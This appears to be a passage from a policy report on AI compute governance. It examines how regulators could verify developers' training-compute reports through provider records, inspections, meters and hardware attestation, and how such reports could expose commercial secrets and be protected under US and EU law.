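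The regulator would therefore need at least five facts for each run: the chip type, the hours reserved, the hours used, the utilisation and how it was defined, and the developer's total. It would also need a rule for deciding which differences to query. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent in a developer's estimate, so querying every 5 per cent difference would waste time. But the regulator should query even a small difference if it could move the model across a threshold.

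### When a developer uses several providers

Now suppose the developer splits the run equally between two providers. Each bills about 2.7 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, each half of the run takes 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Even at peak speed, each provider's chips could have performed only 9.75 × 10²⁴ operations, so each could truthfully tell a regulator that the work on its chips had stayed below 10²⁵. But at 55 per cent utilisation, the model's total would have passed that threshold, and neither provider could have known. Only someone with both sets of records could see that the combined hours allowed for up to 1.95 × 10²⁵ operations.

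Developers have ordinary reasons to use more than one provider, such as price and the number of chips available. Anthropic, for example, rents from several. If a developer lists all its providers under one reference number, the regulator only has to add up their hours. If it leaves one out, the regulator has to link that provider's records to the developer through the customer's identity, which makes know-your-customer checks important.

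Heim and colleagues propose a secure system for providers to share information about customers, but they note that competing providers could break antitrust law by discussing their clients' training runs. Having a regulator or independent body add up the records would avoid most of that risk, which is another reason not to rely on certification by individual providers.

Providers could also give early warnings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each provider keeps a running total of a customer's chip-hours and warns the regulator when it reaches set fractions of the legal threshold. If the warning were set at half the threshold and compute were calculated at the chips' peak speed, both providers in the example would have notified the regulator before their half of the run was complete. The drawback would be more reports about customers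 who never come near the threshold in practice.

Heim and colleagues weren't very worried about developers deliberately splitting a run between providers. They argued that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were set just above current models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below it at each one. This may be true of the American threshold of 10²⁶, at least for models far above it, but not of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which is well below the size of the largest runs. A run of 10²⁵ takes about 7 million chip-hours in this example, which two providers could easily supply.

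They also relied on large training runs needing chips in one place. That is still mostly true at the frontier, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using methods that need little communication between sites. Developers can pre-train a model at one provider and post-train it at another without these methods, because one stage follows the other.

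### Developers that own their data centres

When a developer owns its chips, no outside provider invoices it for compute. Google's data-centre division may keep detailed records of what Google DeepMind uses, and a regulator could require both to file reports. But both answer to the same management, so matching records would be much weaker evidence than if they came from two separate companies. Heim and colleagues compare this arrangement to corporations that run their own banks. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules to keep the computing business sufficiently independent of its in-house customer.

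#### Audits and inspections

An auditor could examine a provider's logs and compare them with a sample of its machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspections as possible today. According to a framework by Brundage and colleagues that the paper cites, the most demanding audits, which use continuous monitoring to catch active deception, aren't yet feasible.

Inspectors need a list of what should be on site. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the Bureau of Industry and Security's licence and export records show what suppliers have shipped over time, not what a data centre holds now. The bureau's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but the bureau does require them, along with reports twice a year, from data centres in its "validated end user" programme. That programme could serve as a model.

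Inspectors who only count machines can also be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works and check its labels for tampering.

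#### Chip-sale records

Sales records come from outside the developer and set an upper limit on its capacity. It is much easier to find out who bought the chips than where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has identified the data centres for only 15 per cent, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

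For a large owner, the limit is too high to be useful for checking any single run. A company with 100,000 chips like those in the example could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year at peak speed, roughly 300 times the EU threshold. Sales records are more useful for checking small owners, because the records can show that a company didn't have enough chips to train a large model without renting more.

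#### Meters and network records

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests counting chip-hours with an electricity meter on the equipment that supplies power to each server, protected by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. This would give a regulator its own record to compare with the provider's log. The electricity bill for a whole site would be much less useful, because the example run, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, uses about 7.6 gigawatt-hours, less than 2 per cent of what a site drawing 50 megawatts consumes in a year.

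Even a perfect meter shows only that the chips were drawing power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses what an inspector could infer from a trusted meter. It assumes that the declared computation took place, because the meter alone can't confirm this. Someone has to check that separately, for example by rerunning part of the computation.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what enters and leaves the data centre. A device on every outside connection would calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes. The inspector could later pick some hashes and have the developer submit the original data to a secure cluster, which would check the data without showing it to the inspector. The device wouldn't directly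 prevent a hidden training run, but it would make it harder to get the results out unnoticed. Both sides would have to trust the device, and the inspector would still need another way to rule out secret communication equipment.

#### Attestation by the hardware

In hardware attestation, the chip produces a signed statement about itself or its work, which the regulator can verify without trusting the developer. Nvidia's H100 can already attest to some facts, such as which approved firmware it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the protected mode needed to attest to a customer's work did not yet extend across several chips, while a frontier run uses thousands. The H100 also has counters that record operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. They are therefore acceptable when a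 cooperative provider reads them, but not when the owner is the company under inspection.

In a related method, proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. Repeating 1 per cent of the example run would take about 54,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $110,000 at $2 per hour. That is modest for a company training models at this scale, but the method requires a cluster that both sides trust, and researchers haven't yet developed a secure and efficient version.

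### Which checks are ready?

Two reviews from 2026 rate many of these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates how technically feasible they are for AI regulation in general. Avellar and Grunewald also rate effectiveness, but cover only methods that governments could introduce within about a year to enforce export controls.

| Check | General feasibility, April 2026 | Rating for export controls, September 2026 |
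|---|---|---|
| Provider billing records | Deployable now | Audits of them are new; medium effectiveness |
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Established; high effectiveness, but invasive |
| Sales and shipping records | Trade-data analysis deployable now; a full chip registry is near-term | Relatively established; low effectiveness |
| Chip location from signal delay | Near-term | New; high effectiveness |
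| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | Not rated |
| Operation counter built into the chip | Needs research and development | Not rated |
| Attestation of a whole training run | Needs research and development | Not rated |
| Proof of training | Needs research and development | Not rated |

The ratings for billing records differ because the reviews assess different things. Providers use these records every day, but nobody audits them for this purpose yet.

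Methods that are ready to use can establish how many chips a company has, where they are and how long they were in use, but those that could confirm a training total without trusting the developer still need research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that counters and similar features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. The views of experts consulted for the UN brief ranged even more widely. The most optimistic expected large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought hardware verification between rival states was impossible.

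Proposals for international agreements usually combine several of these methods. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations. Five include reports of compute use, four include proof of training, and two include know-your-customer checks by compute providers. These proposals are mostly meant for governments that don't trust each other. A domestic regulator can demand documents, question employees under oath and fine a company for lying, so it could start with billing records and inspections while better technical methods are still being developed.

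## What could compute reports expose, and how could they be protected?

The records that let a regulator check a training run would also interest the developer's competitors. A figure that reveals little by itself can reveal much more when a rival combines it with another.

### What a rival could work out

The earlier pre-training run used 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model with 100 billion active parameters. The developer used 5,000 chips for 45 days, at 40 per cent utilisation. In this example, the run started on 1 September.

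| Reported fact | What a rival could infer | Can outsiders already estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training total | The amount of training data, given a guess at the model's size | Closely for many open-weight models, roughly for closed ones |
| Start date and number of chips | When pre-training will finish | Rarely in advance |
| Total and chip-hours together | Utilisation, and so engineering efficiency | Hardly at all |
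| Chip-hours and cost together | The price the developer pays its provider | List prices only |
| Split between stages | Where the developer expects further improvement | Roughly, and usually late |
| Total capacity | The largest run the developer could attempt | Yes, with wide margins |

The total alone doesn't reveal the model's size, because the same 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations would train a model of 50 billion parameters on 26 trillion tokens or one of 200 billion on 6.5 trillion. But competitors can guess at a model's active parameters from how fast it answers and what the developer charges. A competitor that guessed 80 to 120 billion could calculate that the developer had trained the model on about 11 to 16 trillion tokens.

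The start date is most sensitive before the run. If a rival knew the date, the planned total compute and the number of chips, and assumed utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent, it would expect pre-training to end between about 7 and 31 October. It could then bring forward its own release or cut its prices. Once the model is on sale, the dates are of very little use to a rival.

Totals can also reveal efficiency gains. If the finished model took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations and performs as well as an older one that took 2 × 10²⁵, rivals learn that the computation needed can be halved. They don't learn how, but this knowledge might affect what they work on. Similarly, from utilisation figures, a competitor whose chips run at 30 per cent utilisation would learn that another company gets a third more work from the same hardware.

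A cost figure could also hurt the provider. If the developer reported paying $9.7 million for 5.4 million chip-hours, anyone could work out a price of about $1.80 per hour, and the provider's other customers might ask for the same rate.

The trade-secret objection is weak where outsiders can already estimate a model's training compute, as anyone could for Trinity Large from its published parameter and token counts. Estimates for closed models are less certain. Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5 leave its total uncertain by a factor of more than four, so rivals would learn something new even from a total rounded to one significant digit. Stage splits, utilisation and plans for future runs are even harder to estimate from outside.

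A spy or saboteur would probably find a cluster's location, the dates on which it holds a valuable model and the measures protecting the model's weights more useful than the training compute total. Executive Order 14110 asked developers about those measures, so an attacker who obtained the government's file could have learned where security was weak.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

Developers choose to publish little about compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Nine of the questions concern compute. They cover the final training run's operations, time, hardware, provider, energy use, carbon emissions and water use, as well as total compute including research and how the company divides its compute internally.

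The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and in the companies covered, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed a training total of 6 × 10²³ operations and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. It disclosed neither in 2025, although it was still among the top three scorers. A rival could have divided the 2024 operations by the energy used to get about 0.8 to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour, and compared that with its own efficiency. Wan and colleagues don't explain why AI21 Labs stopped disclosing these figures.

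Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque on four subjects, including training compute. It also says that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's report for Gemini 2.5 was late.

IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the index, so a company can disclose extensively and still run an AI business. But IBM, like the other top scorers, sells mainly to companies, which may ask for such documentation. Its models also compete less directly with the most capable ones. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, developers probably won't volunteer much more about compute, and a regulator that wants the figures will have to require them.

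For the index in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the others, including those for Anthropic and xAI. A low score can therefore mean that a company made little effort, rather than that it considered every missing fact a trade secret.

### What cloud partners already see

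A developer that rents its chips may already share much more with its provider than a compute report would contain. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

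The partnership agreements studied gave compute providers access to some of the AI developers' models, training methods and financial results, though the terms varied. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One provider received weekly revenue trends and customer updates. At least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Some partners also placed engineers in each other's companies, and one respondent called this the main way they transferred technical knowledge.

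In an internal document, one provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future AI infrastructure needs. A provider can use such a forecast to decide what data centres to build, and its own AI lab could also use it to learn what a competitor is planning.

Requiring developers to report their total training compute to their provider would therefore make little difference to OpenAI's or Anthropic's relations with these investors. It would matter more to a smaller developer without such a partnership, which would have to disclose its total and get nothing in return. OpenAI and Anthropic received investment and discounted computing for what they shared.

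The provider could also use the information in negotiations. Moving a large operation to another cloud is slow. FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after agreeing to do so. A provider that knew a customer's training schedule could raise prices when leaving would be hardest for the customer.

An investor that might overlook a doubtful report from its partner also gains if its own AI lab can copy the partner's successful methods. One company's documents mentioned the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. The staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they warned against applying their findings to every cloud partnership. The staff's report may have little influence on policy. Two commissioners partly dissented, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, considers its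 significance uncertain because the Trump administration has different priorities.

### When competitors exchange data directly

Competitors might prefer to exchange compute figures among themselves, perhaps through a trade body, instead of giving them to a government. Under American antitrust law, an exchange of sensitive information can be illegal even if the companies never agree on prices. A cloud company that knew its rivals had little spare capacity could keep its prices high without worrying about being undercut. AI developers that knew one another's planned runs might feel less pressure to improve their products.

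Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had guidance for the health-care industry that companies in other industries also used. The agencies generally didn't object to a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each statistic combined data from at least five companies, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it. The agencies then withdrew the guidance, so companies can no longer rely on these conditions to avoid an objection. Reports on frontier training would have struggled to meet them anyway, because one company's training run could easily account for more than 25% of the computation in a three-month period.

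Even if companies filed only with a regulator, publishing the full reports immediately would give competitors the same information as if they had agreed to exchange it.

### Privacy and speech in American law

The US Constitution may also limit what the government can require from providers. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) argues that the government could probably lawfully require providers to report objective usage figures, but may not be able to make them open encrypted data or judge what a model might do. This is one author's analysis, and courts haven't settled several of the questions it depends on.

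The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but it generally doesn't cover information they voluntarily give to a business. In 1979, for example, the Supreme Court held that callers had no right to privacy in the phone numbers they dialled, which the phone company recorded for its own purposes. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs like those numbers. Encrypted training data is more like the content of a call. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys, and their confidential computing services hide data from the provider even while chips process it. Lu argues that customers who use these tools can reasonably expect privacy.

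The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagreed in 2001, comparing encryption to translating a text into another language, which had never given anyone Fourth Amendment protection. Lu answers that only someone with the key can read an encrypted file, and that the Supreme Court has since given digital data more protection, notably in cases about mobile phones.

The Fourth Amendment applies to companies only when they act as government agents. Several appeals courts have held that an internet company that chooses to scan for child abuse images isn't a government agent, even though the law requires it to report any it finds. Lu thinks that, by analogy, the government could require compute providers to report training runs they already know about, as the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. If the law required providers to search customers' files, courts would be more likely to treat them as government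 agents.

Measurements of a chip's power draw fall in between, because they aren't the customer's data but a classifier can use them to infer what the customer is doing. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled that police conducted a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house from outside. Lu notes that the ruling depended mainly on the building being a home, so a data-centre tenant would have a weaker case. The tenant's case might be stronger if the provider had installed the sensors only because the government required them.

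The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are more lenient towards rules requiring commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Chip types, hours and dates probably qualify. But the January 2024 proposal would have required companies to decide whether a model might assist malicious cyber activity. That takes judgement, especially if the customer has encrypted its data, so a court might apply a stricter test.

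Lu thinks a duty to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption would probably fail the stricter test. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in by other means before the courts fully resolved the question. The argument depends on treating encryption software as expression, but other commentators consider it purely functional.

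If Lu is right, a regulator can probably require most of the provider records it needs to match a run, because providers already keep them for billing. It is less certain that a regulator can require utilisation data, because some providers would need new access to a customer's servers to measure it. Lu acknowledges that a regulator limited to safe, easily measured facts may learn less about the risks it cares about.

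### Two confidentiality rules compared

Legal protection for a filed report depends on which law the government used to obtain it. The Defense Production Act, the basis for the 2023 American reporting duty, and Article 78 of the EU AI Act take different approaches:

| | Defense Production Act | Article 78 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Information that the government deems confidential, or for which the company requests confidentiality | Trade secrets, confidential business information and several public interests, without a request |
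| When officials may disclose | When the president decides that withholding would harm national defence | Under specific exceptions; they may also share with foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement |
| Limits on what they may ask | They must first define the purpose and make sure no responsible agency already has adequate data | Only what is strictly necessary |
| Storage | The confidentiality clause sets no security standard | Adequate cybersecurity, and deletion when the data are no longer needed |
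| Penalty for disclosure | Up to $10,000, a year in prison or both, if wilful | None in the article itself |

The American rule gives officials a clear personal reason not to leak a developer's plans. But it protects only against publication and disclosure, so it does little to stop the government from using the figures for another purpose. The president can also lift the protection on grounds of national defence, the same reason Commerce gave for collecting the information.

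Article 78 does more to reduce the damage from a leak, because officials should have less data and delete it sooner. But the AI Office and national authorities in 27 countries can all request a developer's technical documentation, and each one that holds a copy gives hackers another target.

Deleting a developer's compute figure can also prevent a regulator from calculating a model's cumulative total later. Suppose a company modifies an open-weight model two years after its release and reports only the computation it added. The regulator could reasonably argue that it still needs the original developer's figure, but then it might have to keep the data for as long as anyone might build on the model.

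Neither rule seems to cover information that a developer gives directly to its cloud provider. The developer would have to rely on its contract and ordinary trade-secret law, unless the reporting rule restricted what the provider could do with the data.

### Six safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Harm it reduces | What it leaves exposed | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Rivals inferring efficiency or data size | The approximate scale | Too coarse for matching records |
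| Delayed publication | Rivals learning release plans | Anything that stays valuable for years | The public sees old figures |
| Different detail for each recipient | Sharing more than a recipient needs | Whatever the recipients can combine | Recipients can't check one another |
| Aggregate statistics | Exposure of one company | Large companies in a small group | No use for checking a model |
| Limits on reuse | Use against the company for another purpose | Theft and accidental leaks | Other agencies have to ask again |
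| Secure storage | Hacking and espionage | Misuse by authorised people | Slower access, fewer outside checks |

#### Ranges

A range has to use fixed boundaries. If the developer in the example published its pre-training total as 7.8 × 10²⁴ plus or minus 30 per cent, or as "5.46 to 10.14 × 10²⁴", anyone could find the exact total by taking the midpoint. With a standard band of 3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, even a rival that knew the model's exact size could only narrow the training data to between 5 and 17 trillion tokens.

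If the bands' edges match legal thresholds, the public can still see which models are above them. But a band this wide is too imprecise for comparing the developer's total with the provider's chip-hours, so the regulator would need the exact figure even if only the band is published.

#### Delayed publication

A regulator can receive a figure at once and publish it later. For planned runs, publication could wait until the model's release, which would keep the timing confidential while still giving the regulator early notice. Canceled runs are harder because there might never be an obvious date to publish them, and publishing them would show rivals which approaches failed.

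Delaying the publication of compute reports by a year would probably protect most commercial plans, though a large efficiency gain might still interest competitors after that. The delay would also make the reports much less useful to outside researchers, since a computing budget like OpenAI's can triple in a year.

#### Different detail for each recipient

The regulator could receive the full report, while the provider received only a reference number and confirmation that the regulator had accepted the developer's notice. The provider could then allocate the chips without learning the total compute used for training. This would avoid much of the provider's conflict of interest, but the government would have to compare the records itself.

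Companies that build on a model might need only a range for the compute used, and an environmental agency only the electricity used at each site. Even these limited figures could reveal a secret when combined with other information. If a site publishes its monthly electricity use and the press reports that one developer rents all of it, a rival can estimate the developer's chip-hours. Publishing annual figures or combining several sites would make this estimate less precise.

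#### Aggregate statistics

Publishing only industry-wide totals does little to hide each company's figure when there are few companies. For example, a regulator might report that five developers used 100 units of training compute combined. The second-largest, which used 30, can subtract its own figure and see that the other four used 70. If it can estimate that the three smallest used 30 between them, give or take 20 per cent, it can work out that the largest used between 34 and 46.

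Withholding too much can also make a report less useful. To protect trade secrets in its report, the Federal Trade Commission's staff blacked out passages and often wrote that "at least one" provider had a particular right. Readers learn that a provider planned to train on its partner's outputs, but not which provider, so a developer choosing a cloud company can't act on the information.

#### Limits on reuse

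The bureau that would have collected American compute reports also enforces export controls. A developer might hesitate to list every overseas provider if doing so could prompt an investigation under the November 2026 remote-access rule. A ban on using the reports for anything but AI safety could encourage fuller answers. But it would also stop officials from acting on evidence of export violations in the reports, which may be hard to defend.

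The same ban would stop competition authorities from using the reports to study the cloud market. They would have to send their own orders, as the commission did for a study that took a year.

Limits on reuse seem most valuable when applied to providers. A provider could let its compliance staff check customers' notices but bar them from sharing the details with its sales team or AI lab. Such a barrier would probably need outside checks, because the commission found that at least one provider already bases business decisions on data about how often customers choose its own models over others'. Requiring officials to wait before joining a company in the same industry would address a similar risk in government, though it might make technical staff harder to recruit.

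#### Secure storage

A regulator could keep company names and reference numbers in one system and compute figures in another, so a thief would need both. It could also store answers about weight security separately, since most people who work with training totals don't need them. Someone who knew the industry well might still identify companies from the compute figures alone, because only a few train models above 10²⁶ operations.

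Tight security also makes mistakes harder to find. If only a few cleared officials can open the files, outside researchers can't spot when a developer has used the wrong parameter count or left out its synthetic data. Publishing each developer's counting method without the figures would let researchers check part of the work.
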